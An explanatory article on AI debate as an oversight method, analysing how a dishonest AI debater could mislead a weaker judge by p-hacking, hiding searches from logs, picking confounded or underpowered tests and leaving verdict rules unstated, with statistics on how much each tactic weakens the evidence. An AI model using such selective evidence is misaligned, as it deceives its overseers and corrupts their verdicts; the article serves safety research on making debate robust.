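# Selective choice of experiments and analyses by adversarial AI debaters

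## How an AI debate can come to rest on an experiment

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, decides who won. Much of the research on debate concerns disputes that careful reading or reasoning can settle. Other disputes depend on a fact about the world, and the natural way to settle them is to run an experiment or a statistical test. If the debaters choose the test, the one defending a false answer may win by presenting real, reproducible results that it selected from many others.

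### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by going easy on its opponent. The paper proposes using the game to train models. Copies of a model play it many times and are rewarded according to the judge's verdicts. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

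The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to defend an entire false story, while its opponent only has to refute one part of it. If the claim holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and training should push both debaters to do so. Irving and colleagues treat whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

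Evidence on whether debate helps judges is mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sums up earlier experiments in which judges did better with two opposed debaters than with a single adviser who had to defend a wrong answer half the time. But *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes tests in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. The kind of judge seems to matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the result in its title from five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with language models, all on scientific and technological discoveries.

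Experimenters usually assign the sides, so that one debater must defend a wrong answer. That one is the dishonest debater, whatever its intentions.

### From a broad question to a leaf claim

A judge who cannot check a whole argument may still be able to check one step of it, and the debaters' job is to find that step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Alice, the first debater, claims to know how many primes there are below a number so large that the judge could not count them. She must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and Bob, the second debater, points to it. Alice then splits that half and gives two new counts, and Bob again points to a wrong one. After about twenty rounds, a range of a million numbers has shrunk to one. The judge checks whether that number is prime, and the answer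 decides the debate. Debates about everyday questions can narrow in the same way. For example, a dispute over whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali may end up depending on how quickly the passport office works.

The small claim at the end is called the leaf claim because the full argument can be pictured as a tree of claims and supporting claims. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's early experiments with human debaters, described one debater as having a tree in its head and the other as walking down it looking for a leaf with a flaw.

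Those early experiments showed why the narrowing needs rules. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that in free-form debates, the dishonest side could dodge questions and steer the conversation away from the weak parts of its case. The team moved to a format in which each side supports its position with two to four short claims, the other side objects, and the debate continues on one contested objection. The judge decides the final round, which should concern something very narrow, and that verdict settles the earlier rounds.

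Later theory has the same structure. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent that does quantitative social science research as its running example. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and one debater, Alice, says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks one at random from her two thirds and finds a misdescribed one with probability at least (1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4. Over repeated debates he almost surely catches her, without reading the whole literature.

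### Why an experiment is an attractive way to finish

The judge can settle some leaf claims by looking, such as whether a number is prime or whether a quotation appears in a text, but an empirical claim needs more than that. Irving and colleagues remark that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. An experiment provides the missing observation. It yields a number that neither debater can change by arguing, and a judge who knows little of the subject can read it. An experiment also saves rounds of debate. To debate even a plain average over a large data set, the debaters would have to keep splitting the data until they reached a single record, whereas a short program computes the average at once.

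The formal model in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) allows an experiment to settle a debate. The judge can consult an "oracle", a black box that answers queries and can stand for observations and real-world data as well as human judgement. The paper's worked example is a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One debater carries out a plan that includes leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. If the other objects to an exclusion, human raters judge only that question. If the first debater had estimated a 3/4 chance that a person would see the flaw, it wins as long as the share of raters who see it is close enough to 3/4.

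Experimenters have had reasons to avoid purely empirical leaf claims. Barnes and colleagues had trouble with a question about slinkies (coiled spring toys) because videos plainly show what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why. They wrote that they neither expected nor required debate to work when a debater has data but no explanation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's instructions for mathematical questions rule out all tools, including code execution, for everyone.

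### A running example

Suppose a debate about making a language model more truthful has narrowed to the leaf claim that adding certain documents to the model's training data lowers its rate of false answers. The debaters can test this by training one copy of the model with the documents and one without, asking both copies questions, and counting each copy's false answers.

That plan leaves open which model to test, how large it should be, which questions to ask it, and whether a refusal counts as a false answer, counts as a correct one, or is excluded. A specification is a complete set of such choices, covering the data, the exclusions, the outcome measure, the comparison, the statistical model and the statistic. The menu is the set of specifications that a competent judge would accept as reasonable for the claim. In this example, it contains 20.

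The example has two versions:

- **Version A:** the documents have no effect, and the dishonest debater says that they lower the rate of false answers.
- **Version B:** the documents really do lower it, and the dishonest debater denies this.

To keep the arithmetic simple, the example treats the 20 specifications as independent, as if each used its own models and questions. Real analyses often share data, which tends to make their results correlated.

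### What one test result is worth

For example, in a single specification, each copy of the model answers its own random sample of 1,000 questions. The copy trained without the documents gets 200 wrong, and the copy trained with them gets 170 wrong. This gap could be due to chance, so a statistical test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the documents' favour if the documents made no difference (the null hypothesis). That frequency, called the p-value, is about 0.04 for these counts. The test is one-sided because only a fall in wrong answers would support the claim.

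Before seeing the data, the tester fixes a significance threshold, here 5%, and calls the result significant if the p-value is at or below it. When the null hypothesis is true, the test is still significant 5% of the time, and these results are false positives. Power is the probability that the test is significant when an effect of a stated size exists. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give 80% as a figure that researchers often aim for or claim, and every specification in version B has 80% power. With 1,000 questions per copy, a test has that power when the true error rate falls from 20% to a little under 16%.

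So even if nobody does anything wrong, on average one of the 20 specifications is significant in version A, and four of the 20 are not significant in version B.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result bears on the claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

| Result of one test | Probability if the documents help | Probability if they do not | Likelihood ratio |
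|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 |
| Not significant | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.21 |

A judge who starts at even odds should move to about 94% confidence in the claim after a significant result, and to about 17% after a non-significant one. So one test is good evidence in either direction, provided that nobody chose it for its result. Greenland and colleagues stress that the p-value calculation itself assumes, along with the null hypothesis, that the analyst did not use the results to decide which analysis to present. A p-value may be small because someone selected it for being small (the danger in version A), or large because someone selected it for being large (the danger in version B).

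Judges may well miss this. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings were widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. A common one is to mistake the p-value for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The dishonest debater in version B benefits from another old mistake, treating a non-significant result as proof that there is no effect. Greenland and colleagues describe five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10. None is significant alone, but together they give a p-value of 0.01. Greenland and colleagues also calculate that two tests of a real effect, each with 80% power, give one significant and one non-significant result 32% of the time, so such a split is quite ordinary.

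The judge also needs a verdict rule, stated or unstated, to turn estimates into "claim supported" or "not supported". The most obvious rule is to count the claim as supported if the test presented is statistically significant, and as not supported otherwise.

### Selection, fabrication and coding errors

A debater could also cheat more crudely by inventing a result, and rerunning the analysis is a fair defence against that. *Pragmatic reproducible research* (Rasmussen, Whitley and Welty, 2023) defines reproducibility as the ability to recreate results from the same data, code and documentation, down to the same estimates and p-values. If the judge reruns the debater's code on the debater's data and gets a different number, the reported number was wrong.

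Coding errors are harder to catch, since faulty code gives the same wrong answer every time, but the evidence is still in the files. *Five selfish reasons to work reproducibly* retells the case of Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two biostatisticians who found errors in a series of prominent papers by cancer researchers at Duke University. Patient numbers did not match, labels had been swapped, and some samples appeared several times with conflicting annotations. The analysis was hard to reconstruct because it was not transparent, but anyone could have seen the errors if the data had been laid out properly.

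A judge cannot detect selection by checking the reported analysis. In version A, the dishonest debater tries specifications until one gives a p-value of 0.04, then shows the judge only that one. The data are genuine, the code is correct and the specification is reasonable, so the judge gets 0.04 again when rerunning it. The debater has left out the results that would change the judge's mind. Fresh data could expose a lucky result, but collecting them means running another experiment. Selection also does not require an intention to deceive. *Internal replication of computational workflows in scientific research* lists researchers' own confirmation bias as a threat to their findings even without fraud or error.

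The usual reasoning about why debate works also doesn't cover selection. Bob's one-in-four chance of catching Alice depends on some of her leaves being false. Li and colleagues require the rule for combining leaves to give the right verdict on the main claim whenever the answers to the leaves are right. "This specification gives a p-value of 0.04" is a true leaf, but the rule "the claim stands if the test presented is significant" turns it into a false verdict, so the rule fails their requirement. The flaw lies in the rule and in the unstated premise that nobody picked the test for its result.

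Barnes and colleagues saw something similar to selective choice of experiments in their physics debates, where dishonest arguments often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true. Similarly, debaters in the 2018 image experiment could not lie about a pixel but could choose which pixels to reveal. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* assumes, among other things, that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. Selective evidence could make that assumption false even when the judge is careful.

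### Where the choices come in

Greenland and colleagues say that statistical inference depends on assumptions about how researchers collected the data, analysed them and chose which results to present. A debater can make a self-serving choice at each of these steps.

A debater can choose which experiment to run. In the running example, this means choosing the model, the number of documents and the questions. A debater arguing that a real effect doesn't exist has reason to prefer a small test that will probably miss it.

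Whoever analyzes the data has to decide how to handle refusals, which questions to drop as ambiguous, and whether to compare averages or look within groups of questions. Li and colleagues mention a requirement that a research task may leave unstated: an agent should not compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build its analysis on the most surprising one.

Finally, a debater can report one result and omit the others. Barnes and colleagues' rules for cross-examination openly allow something similar. A debater may put the same question to copies of its opponent around ten times and pick which answer the judge sees. This makes sense when the aim is to show an inconsistency, because a contradiction is real however many attempts it took to find. Repeated attempts do weaken experimental evidence, so a p-value of 0.04 obtained on the tenth try no longer carries a likelihood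 ratio of 16.

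## Multiple comparisons and forking paths

The value of a significant result as evidence depends on how the debater came to show it. A debater might run 20 tests and show the judge the best one. This creates the problem of multiple comparisons, because every extra test is another chance for luck to produce a significant result. Another debater might look over the data, notice where the documents seem to have helped, and run a single test there. Letting the data decide which analysis to run is known as forking paths, and it causes a similar problem even if the debater runs only one analysis. A complete log of computations would reveal the 20 tests, but it would not show that the second debater chose its single test after looking at the data.

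P-hacking means choosing among analyses by their results in order to reach statistical significance. A dishonest debater has an obvious reason to do it.

### The chance of a lucky result

In version A of the running example, each test has a 95% chance of not being significant. For independent tests these chances multiply, so m tests all come out non-significant with probability 0.95^m. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore

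1 − (1 − 0.05)^m

For the menu of 20 specifications, 0.95^20 is about 0.36, so the dishonest debater finds something to show 64% of the time.

With no limit on the menu, a debater testing one specification after another would need 20 attempts on average to get a favourable result. *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) gives the same figure for a significant result in either direction, but 40 attempts for one in the predicted direction. The number doubles because the usual two-sided test splits its 5% false-positive rate between rises and falls. The running example uses a one-sided test, so 20 applies there. With two-sided tests, the debater's chance of at least one favourable result on the menu would drop from 64% to about 40%.

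Correlation between the tests also lowers the chance of a false positive. If all 20 tests used the same answers from the same two models, a sample that made the documents look good by chance would do so in most of the tests, and any other sample would leave the debater with little to find. If the tests always agreed, running all 20 would leave the chance at 5%, the same as running one. In *Big little lies*, Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023) simulated a researcher who tries seven statistical tests on the same two groups of numbers. These tests gave at least one false positive about 7.5% of the time, compared with 30% for seven independent tests. A dishonest debater therefore gains more from trying new models and new questions than from running more statistical tests on the same answers.

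### What the judge should infer

A significant result from one test that the debater named in advance has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05 = 16. Suppose instead the judge knows that the debater would search the whole menu and show a significant result if it found one. If the documents help, the search is practically certain to succeed, because 20 tests with 80% power almost never all miss. If they don't help, it succeeds 64% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1/0.64, or 1.6.

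| Independent tests searched | Chance of a significant result if the documents help | Chance if they do not | Likelihood ratio | Judge's confidence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 9.8 | 91% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 23% | 4.4 | 82% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |

Much of the damage comes early, with five tests already cutting the ratio from 16 to 4.4.

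In practice the judge won't know whether the debater searched. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that it searched all 20 specifications and a 90% chance that it ran just one, the likelihood ratio is about 7.5. So even a fairly mild suspicion roughly halves the ratio, compared with knowing that the debater ran one test. At a 50% chance of a search, the ratio is 2.6. An honest debater may have run one test of a real effect and reported it faithfully, but a judge who cannot tell it from a searcher has to discount its result in the same way.

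In version B, where the documents do help, the dishonest debater wants a test that misses the effect. Each test has a 20% chance of missing it, so the search takes about five attempts on average, and there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 tests misses. If the documents had no effect, the debater would almost always find a non-significant test. A non-significant result picked from the menu therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.99, compared with 0.21 for one that wasn't selected for its result, so the judge should ignore it. With these numbers, it is much easier to hide a real effect than to produce a false one.

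All these ratios assume the judge learns only whether the test was significant. A careful judge can sometimes learn more from the p-value itself. If the documents help as much as version B assumes, the smallest of 20 independent p-values will typically be around 0.00001. So if a debater has run all 20 tests and its smallest p-value is 0.04, that is strong evidence against its claim. To draw this conclusion, the judge must know that the debater ran every test and roughly how large the effect would be if the claim were true.

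### How ordinary choices add up

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, found that taking four common liberties in one study makes a false positive almost as likely as running twenty independent tests does. They simulated 15,000 samples of random data with no effect in them, starting from two conditions with 20 observations each. They applied a set of analyses to each sample and counted how often at least one was significant at the 5% level.

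| Liberty taken | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Testing two related outcome measures and their average | 9.5% |
| Adding 10 observations per condition if the first test is not significant | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or looking for an effect that differs by gender | 11.7% |
| Running three conditions and comparing any two, or all three | 12.6% |
| The first two liberties together | 14.4% |
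| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Each of these has a counterpart in the running example. A debater could score false answers in two ways, ask more questions after a disappointing result, adjust for the topic of the question, or train three models on different amounts of the documents and compare whichever pair looks best. Using all four produces a false positive about as often as running 18 independent tests. Even if such a search always gave a significant result when an effect was real, that result would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.607, or about 1.6.

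Simmons and colleagues also took these liberties in an experiment with real participants. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, then asked for their dates of birth. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger than the other group (p = 0.040). A song cannot change anyone's date of birth, but the analysis was legitimate and the report was truthful.

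The 61% figure applies to a researcher who takes all four liberties and needs only one success, and does not estimate how often researchers do that. *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) says the article shook psychology because it suggested that most published results in the field could be false positives. The simulations alone cannot establish this, because it depends on how many researchers take the liberties and how many of the effects they study are real. The 61% figure is the useful one for debate, because the game rewards a dishonest debater for using every liberty the rules allow.

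Stefan and Schönbrodt extended this work to 12 p-hacking strategies. Some involve choosing among outcome measures, experimental conditions, subgroups or statistical tests. Others change the data by dropping outliers, filling in missing values, transforming a variable, cutting it into categories or removing items from a questionnaire. The rest are adding control variables, stopping data collection once the result is significant, and rounding a p-value down. All the simulations used data with no effect and a 5% significance threshold.

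The false positive rate varied widely by strategy. Choosing among 10 uncorrelated outcome measures produced a false positive about 40% of the time, as the formula predicts. Trying 12 ways of detecting outliers raised the rate to almost 30%, and unrestricted transformations raised it above 25%. Cutting a variable into categories in different ways added only about five percentage points. Combining strategies raised the rate further in one of the two simulated workflows, but with diminishing returns. For example, excluding outliers added 10 points when used alone but only 3.5 points as the last of several strategies, because all of them worked on the same data.

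Stefan and Schönbrodt also found that larger samples rarely protect against p-hacking when there is no effect. In the running example, asking each model 10,000 questions instead of 1,000 would leave the false-positive rate at 5% per test, but it would shrink the false effects. A drop in the error rate has to be about three percentage points to be significant with 1,000 questions per model, but only about one point with 10,000. A large sample therefore gives some protection to a judge who asks how large the effect is as well as whether it is significant.

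Existing methods for detecting p-hacking would not help this judge, who may have only a single result at the end of a debate. These methods look for odd patterns in the p-values of many studies, and Stefan and Schönbrodt point out that they cannot show whether a single result was p-hacked.

### A single test can be enough

Suppose the questions in the running example fall into two equal groups, one about medicine and one about history. The debater plots the error rates, sees that the documents seem to have helped more in medicine, and tests only the medical questions. In version A, with equal error rates in the two groups, picking the group with the larger fall in errors is the same as picking the one with the smaller p-value. The false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95^2, or nearly 10%, even though the debater ran only one test. If the debater could pick the smallest p-value among all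 20 specifications by eye just as accurately, the rate would be 64%.

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, described this problem by comparing four ways to arrive at a test:

1. There is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
2. There are many possible tests, and the researcher commits to one before seeing the data.
3. The researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one on different data.
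4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

When critics raise multiple comparisons, researchers tend to think they are being accused of running many tests and reporting the best one. They reply, often truthfully, that they ran only one. Gelman and Loken believe them, but think the data guided the choice of that test. In a later blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman adds that decisions about cleaning and coding the data create forking paths just as decisions about the statistical analysis do.

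One of Gelman and Loken's cases is a 2013 study of 100 internet volunteers and 24 students, in which the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times as likely as other women to wear red or pink. In reply to criticism, Beall and Tracy said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this but argue that the hypothesis still left the analysis open, since an effect for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. The choice of days was open too. Beall and Tracy compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, which they counted as fertile, with all other days. Another team, publishing in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If many women had happened to wear red in the first few days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could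 have left those days out by using the other team's rule, and felt that they were simply following the literature.

Gelman and Loken's argument depends on what researchers would have done with data they never saw. They admit that this is "somewhat paradoxical", but they think that anyone who uses p-values has to accept it. A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce such a result, and calculating that requires knowing what the researcher would have done with the other data that chance might have produced. Their argument shows that the evidence for the claim about red clothing is weaker than the p-value suggests, but not that the claim is false.

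It is also hard to check what a researcher would have done with different data, and this favours a dishonest debater. A judge can verify from a log that the debater ran only one test, but unless the debater named that test beforehand, the judge has to trust that the debater would have run it regardless of the data.

### How wide the menu can be

A debater with only two acceptable analyses to choose from could do limited damage, but real studies can allow many more. Simmons and colleagues reviewed the rules that about 30 psychology articles used for reaction times that were too fast to be genuine. Some excluded the fastest 2.5%, some excluded times more than two standard deviations below the average, and others excluded times below 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds. None of these rules is necessarily wrong, so a researcher could defend any of them.

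In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) measured how much results can vary when different teams analyse the same data. They gave 29 teams of analysts (61 people) records of 2,053 professional footballers and the referees they had played under, and asked them whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The analysts came from fields including psychology, statistics and economics, and nobody rewarded them for a particular answer.

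The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. They reported their results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and a number above 1 means darker-skinned players had greater odds of a red card. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. This spread remained after the teams had commented on each other's methods and had a chance to revise their own.

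If that question were a leaf claim, both debaters could cite respectable analyses. One could choose from 20 significant results and the other from nine non-significant ones, including an estimate on the opposite side of 1. A judge could not settle the question by trusting the better analysts, because neither expertise, prior beliefs nor peer ratings of quality explained the differences in results. But no team found a significant effect in the opposite direction, so a debater claiming that referees favoured darker-skinned players would have no significant result to cite.

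### When the searcher is an AI

In their simulations, Stefan and Schönbrodt assumed that human researchers know only a few methods for each step, do not write scripts to run through every option, and eventually run out of patience. An AI debater need not have any of these limits.

The cost of new data also used to limit searching. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that recruiting and paying human participants makes a long search expensive, whereas another run of an experiment on a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro writes about human researchers who experiment on AI systems, but the running example is a similar experiment, and an AI debater could do the searching itself.

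To show how much a researcher's choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Varying the model, instructions, questions and treatment of outliers gave 2,430 specifications, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Someone choosing among the specifications could report human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and support that finding with results from three different models that agreed.

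A debater with many tests to choose from can easily produce this kind of false agreement. If there is no real effect, a debater who runs 20 independent tests has about an 8% chance of finding at least three significant results, and one who runs 100 has an 88% chance. Very small p-values also become easy to find, because the smallest p-value among m such tests averages 1/(m + 1), which is about 0.05 for 20 tests and 0.0004 for 2,430. Specifications as closely related as Vaccaro's would give less extreme results, but a judge impressed by a p-value of 0.001 still needs to know how large the search was.

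Vaccaro notes that such searches often leave no trace in the published work. In a debate, a hidden search consists of the tests that a debater ran, or could predict, before showing one to the judge. Logging every test that a debater runs is the obvious remedy, but the log can miss searching done before the logging began. The debater may also predict results well enough that it doesn't need to run the losing tests. Stefan and Schönbrodt observe that the false-positive rate depends on how many tests a researcher would have been willing to run, not on how many came before the first success. Similarly, a debater that can predict the results of all 20 specifications has searched all 20, even if the log contains one run.

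However, a debater cannot predict how chance will affect a random sample that nobody has drawn yet. If the judge draws new questions and trains new models after the debater has chosen its test, each specification in version A has the same 5% chance of a false positive, no matter how skilled the debater is at prediction. That skill helps when the result already exists in some form, as with a public data set that the debater saw during training or an experiment that it can repeat privately with the same random numbers. It also helps when some specifications favour one answer for reasons other than chance.

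### Does selection change the evidence?

Statisticians and philosophers disagree about whether a search weakens the evidence or only makes the report of it incomplete. One side accepts the likelihood principle, which *"Intentions" is the new code word for "error probabilities"* (2015) explains as the view that, given a statistical model, the likelihood ratio contains all the information in the data. On this view, it makes no difference how many other tests the researcher ran or when they planned to stop. *philosophy laden meta statistics is the new technical activism* (2016) quotes Goodman, who wrote in 1999 that adjusting the measure of evidence for considerations unrelated to the data "defies scientific sense".

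Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, takes the other side. In her "error-statistical" view, a result supports a claim only if the test had a good chance of exposing the claim's flaws. In version A, a search through 20 specifications succeeds 64% of the time even though the claim is false, so by this standard its success gives the claim little support. In *Statistical "reforms" without philosophy are blind* (2015), Mayo argues that p-values have an advantage over likelihood ratios because selection changes p-values but leaves likelihood ratios the same. She also rejects the reply that the evidence is sound and that doubts about the search belong in the judge's prior beliefs. She argues in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) that selection affects the test's ability to find errors, not how believable the hypothesis is.

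In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, Mayo accepts some searches, such as looking through a database for a match to a criminal's DNA. The crime is known to be real and the matching procedure is reliable, so searching more records helps to find the right person. Searching 20 specifications for an effect that may not exist is different, because each additional specification makes a false result more likely.

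When a judge sees only one result, the two views agree more than the dispute suggests. The judge has observed that a debater who could choose from 20 specifications showed a significant one. The probability of this is almost 1 if the documents help and 0.64 if they don't, so a likelihood ratio that accounts for the choice is 1.6. Mayo's reasoning leads to the same practical conclusion from the 64% error rate. Ignoring the debater's choice would wrongly give a ratio of 16. Gelman and Loken similarly say that Bayesian analysis, which updates beliefs using likelihoods, should take account of all the data, not just the comparison that someone chose to highlight. Replacing p-values with Bayes factors, the Bayesian version of a likelihood ratio, does not solve the problem by itself. Stefan and Schönbrodt found that p-hacking also inflated Bayes factors when analysts calculated them in the ordinary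 way.

A judge who sees all 20 results does not need to guess at the debater's choices. If the tests are independent, each significant result multiplies the odds by 16 and each non-significant one multiplies them by 0.21. One significant result and 19 non-significant ones give a ratio of about two in a trillion, which is overwhelming evidence against the documents helping in the way version B assumes. The evidence favours the claim once eight results are significant. A judge who used that threshold for the verdict would be wrong fewer than two times in 100,000, in version A or version B. It makes no difference which result the debater pointed to, or whether it had predicted the others. The likelihood view therefore seems right here that the debater's intentions are irrelevant. Mayo can also accept the verdict, because a rule based on all 20 results has very low error rates. If the tests share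 data, however, the judge cannot simply multiply the ratios. In the football study, 20 significant analyses of one data set were far from being 20 independent pieces of evidence.

The views do differ on a debater that reports every answer but keeps adding questions until the test is significant. Mayo quotes three supporters of the likelihood principle, Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who accepted that an experimenter who does this is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. But they held that the data mean the same as if the experimenter had planned that sample size from the start.

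Which view serves the judge better depends on the verdict rule. If the rule is "significant at the 5% level", Mayo's objection is decisive, because a debater can always win by collecting data until the result is significant. Simmons and colleagues found that even checking only from the 10th to the 50th observation per condition, after each new one, gave a false positive 22% of the time. The judge could instead calculate the likelihood ratio for one effect size fixed in advance, such as a fall in the error rate from 20% to 16%. When the documents have no effect, this ratio averages 1, so it can reach 16 at most one time in 16. A standard mathematical result shows that this limit holds even if the debater can stop collecting data whenever it likes. The limit no longer holds if the debater can also choose the effect size after seeing the data.

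## Choosing a test that favours one answer from the start

A debater could avoid the problems of searching by naming one specification in advance, running it once and reporting the result, and the p-value would need no correction for multiple tests. But the debater could still have picked a test that was likely to favour its side whichever answer was true. This bias comes from the design of the test rather than from luck, so correcting for multiple tests would not remove it, and repeating the test on fresh data would usually give the same misleading result.

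### Testing a neighbouring claim

The leaf claim in the running example is about how often the model gives false answers. Suppose the dishonest debater in version A proposes to count an answer as false only if the model states it confidently. Documents that teach the model to add "I may be wrong" would then lower the count, even if the model were wrong as often as before. The result would be good evidence about the model's confidence, and would mislead a judge only if the judge took it as evidence about truthfulness.

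If another language model does the scoring, the definition of a false answer may be hard to see because it depends on that model's instructions. Vaccaro asks researchers to commit in advance to the scoring instructions and the version of the scoring model. This stops them from changing the measure later, but they may still choose the wrong one at the start.

A debater can also keep the right measure but apply it only to questions that favour its answer. Suppose the documents cover 5% of the topics that users ask about. On those topics the documents cut the error rate from 20% to 10%, but on all others they raise it from 20% to 21%. Overall, the error rate rises to about 20.5%, so the leaf claim is false. A test that used only the covered topics would show errors falling by half, and a larger sample of the same topics would make the judge more confident in the wrong answer.

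*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes a real case involving 111 randomised trials of an energy-saving programme in the United States. The company behind the programme ran it with local utilities, and the early trials tended to be at sites where it worked especially well. The effect declined at later sites. Although the trials covered more than eight million people, they were a poor guide to the average effect in the whole population.

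AI systems that do research may make similar choices. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) examines whether such systems favour benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) that easily yield high scores, and reports evidence that two open-source systems chose benchmarks inappropriately.

### Confounded comparisons

A comparison is confounded if the two groups differ in something besides the factor being tested. In the running example, adding documents to the training data also means training the model for longer. Suppose the extra training alone lowers the error rate from 20% to a little under 16%, whatever the documents contain. In version A, the test is significant 80% of the time instead of 5%. If the documents also lowered the error rate by the same amount, the test would be significant almost every time, so a significant result has a likelihood ratio of only about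 1/0.80, or 1.25. A judge who starts at even odds should move to 56% confidence in the claim, but one who misses the confounding will move to 94%.

Asking more questions makes this worse. With 10,000 questions per copy, the test would give a significant result almost every time in version A too, so the judge would learn nothing from it. Training the other copy for just as long on unrelated text would fix the problem.

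In medicine, confounding often arises when researchers decide which patients get the treatment. Di Tillio and colleagues cite work by Schulz, who found that investigators held sealed envelopes up to the light to learn which group the next patient would join. They could then steer patients who were likely to do well into the treatment group. Trials with poor allocation concealment reported treatment effects 40% larger than properly randomised trials did.

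Di Tillio and colleagues argue that random allocation began partly as a way to settle disputes between rivals. In a text published in 1662, the physician Jan Baptiste van Helmont challenged supporters of bloodletting to a contest. The two sides would take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and other illnesses, divide them in two by casting lots, treat one half each, and see "how many funerals each of us will have". The loser would pay 300 florins. Each side would have wanted the healthier patients, and drawing lots was a fair way to divide them. Nobody knows whether the contest took place.

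### Leaving the verdict rule unstated

Van Helmont's contest had a clear way to decide the winner, which the test in the Book of Daniel lacked. Daniel proposes that he and three companions live on pulses and water for ten days, after which an official will compare their appearance with that of young men who eat the king's food. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that Daniel chose the subjects, included himself, and defined the outcome so loosely that the judgement could only be subjective.

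A numerical result can be just as open to interpretation. In the running example, the fall from 200 to 170 wrong answers out of 1,000 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test, but not in a two-sided test, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. A judge who thinks a fall must be at least five percentage points to matter should reject the claim under either test, since this fall is three points.

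If nobody has stated how the results will determine the verdict, each debater can wait for the results and then argue for the rule that suits it. The dispute then shifts to which rule to use, which the data cannot settle. Vaccaro recommends fixing the statistical test and the decision rule before collecting data, including the significance threshold or the smallest effect that would count. The judge also has to check that the analysis code follows the rule, since an AI agent writing the code could drop it.

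### A test too weak to find anything

In version B, the dishonest debater needs about five attempts on average to find a test on the menu that happens to miss the real effect, but it needs only one attempt if it chooses a test with low power.

The debater could reduce the test's power to about 10% in several ways. It could ask each copy about 20 questions instead of 1,000. It could keep the 1,000 questions but use only about 15% of the documents, if the effect is proportional to the number of documents. It could also choose questions so easy that the model gets only 1% of them wrong. If the documents remove a fifth of those errors, a test with 1,000 questions per copy has about 12% power. The low power of this last design is hard to spot because the sample looks large.

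A non-significant result from a weak test is almost worthless as evidence:

| Power of the test | Chance of a non-significant result if the documents help | Chance if they do not | Likelihood ratio in favour of "no effect" | Judge's confidence in "no effect", from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 95% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 1.06 | 51% |

A judge who reads both the first result and the last as "no effect found" is badly misled by the last. A judge who applies the rule "supported if significant, otherwise not supported" makes the same mistake. Under that rule, the dishonest debater can, without hiding anything, raise its chance of winning from 20% to 90% by using the 10% test instead of the 80% test.

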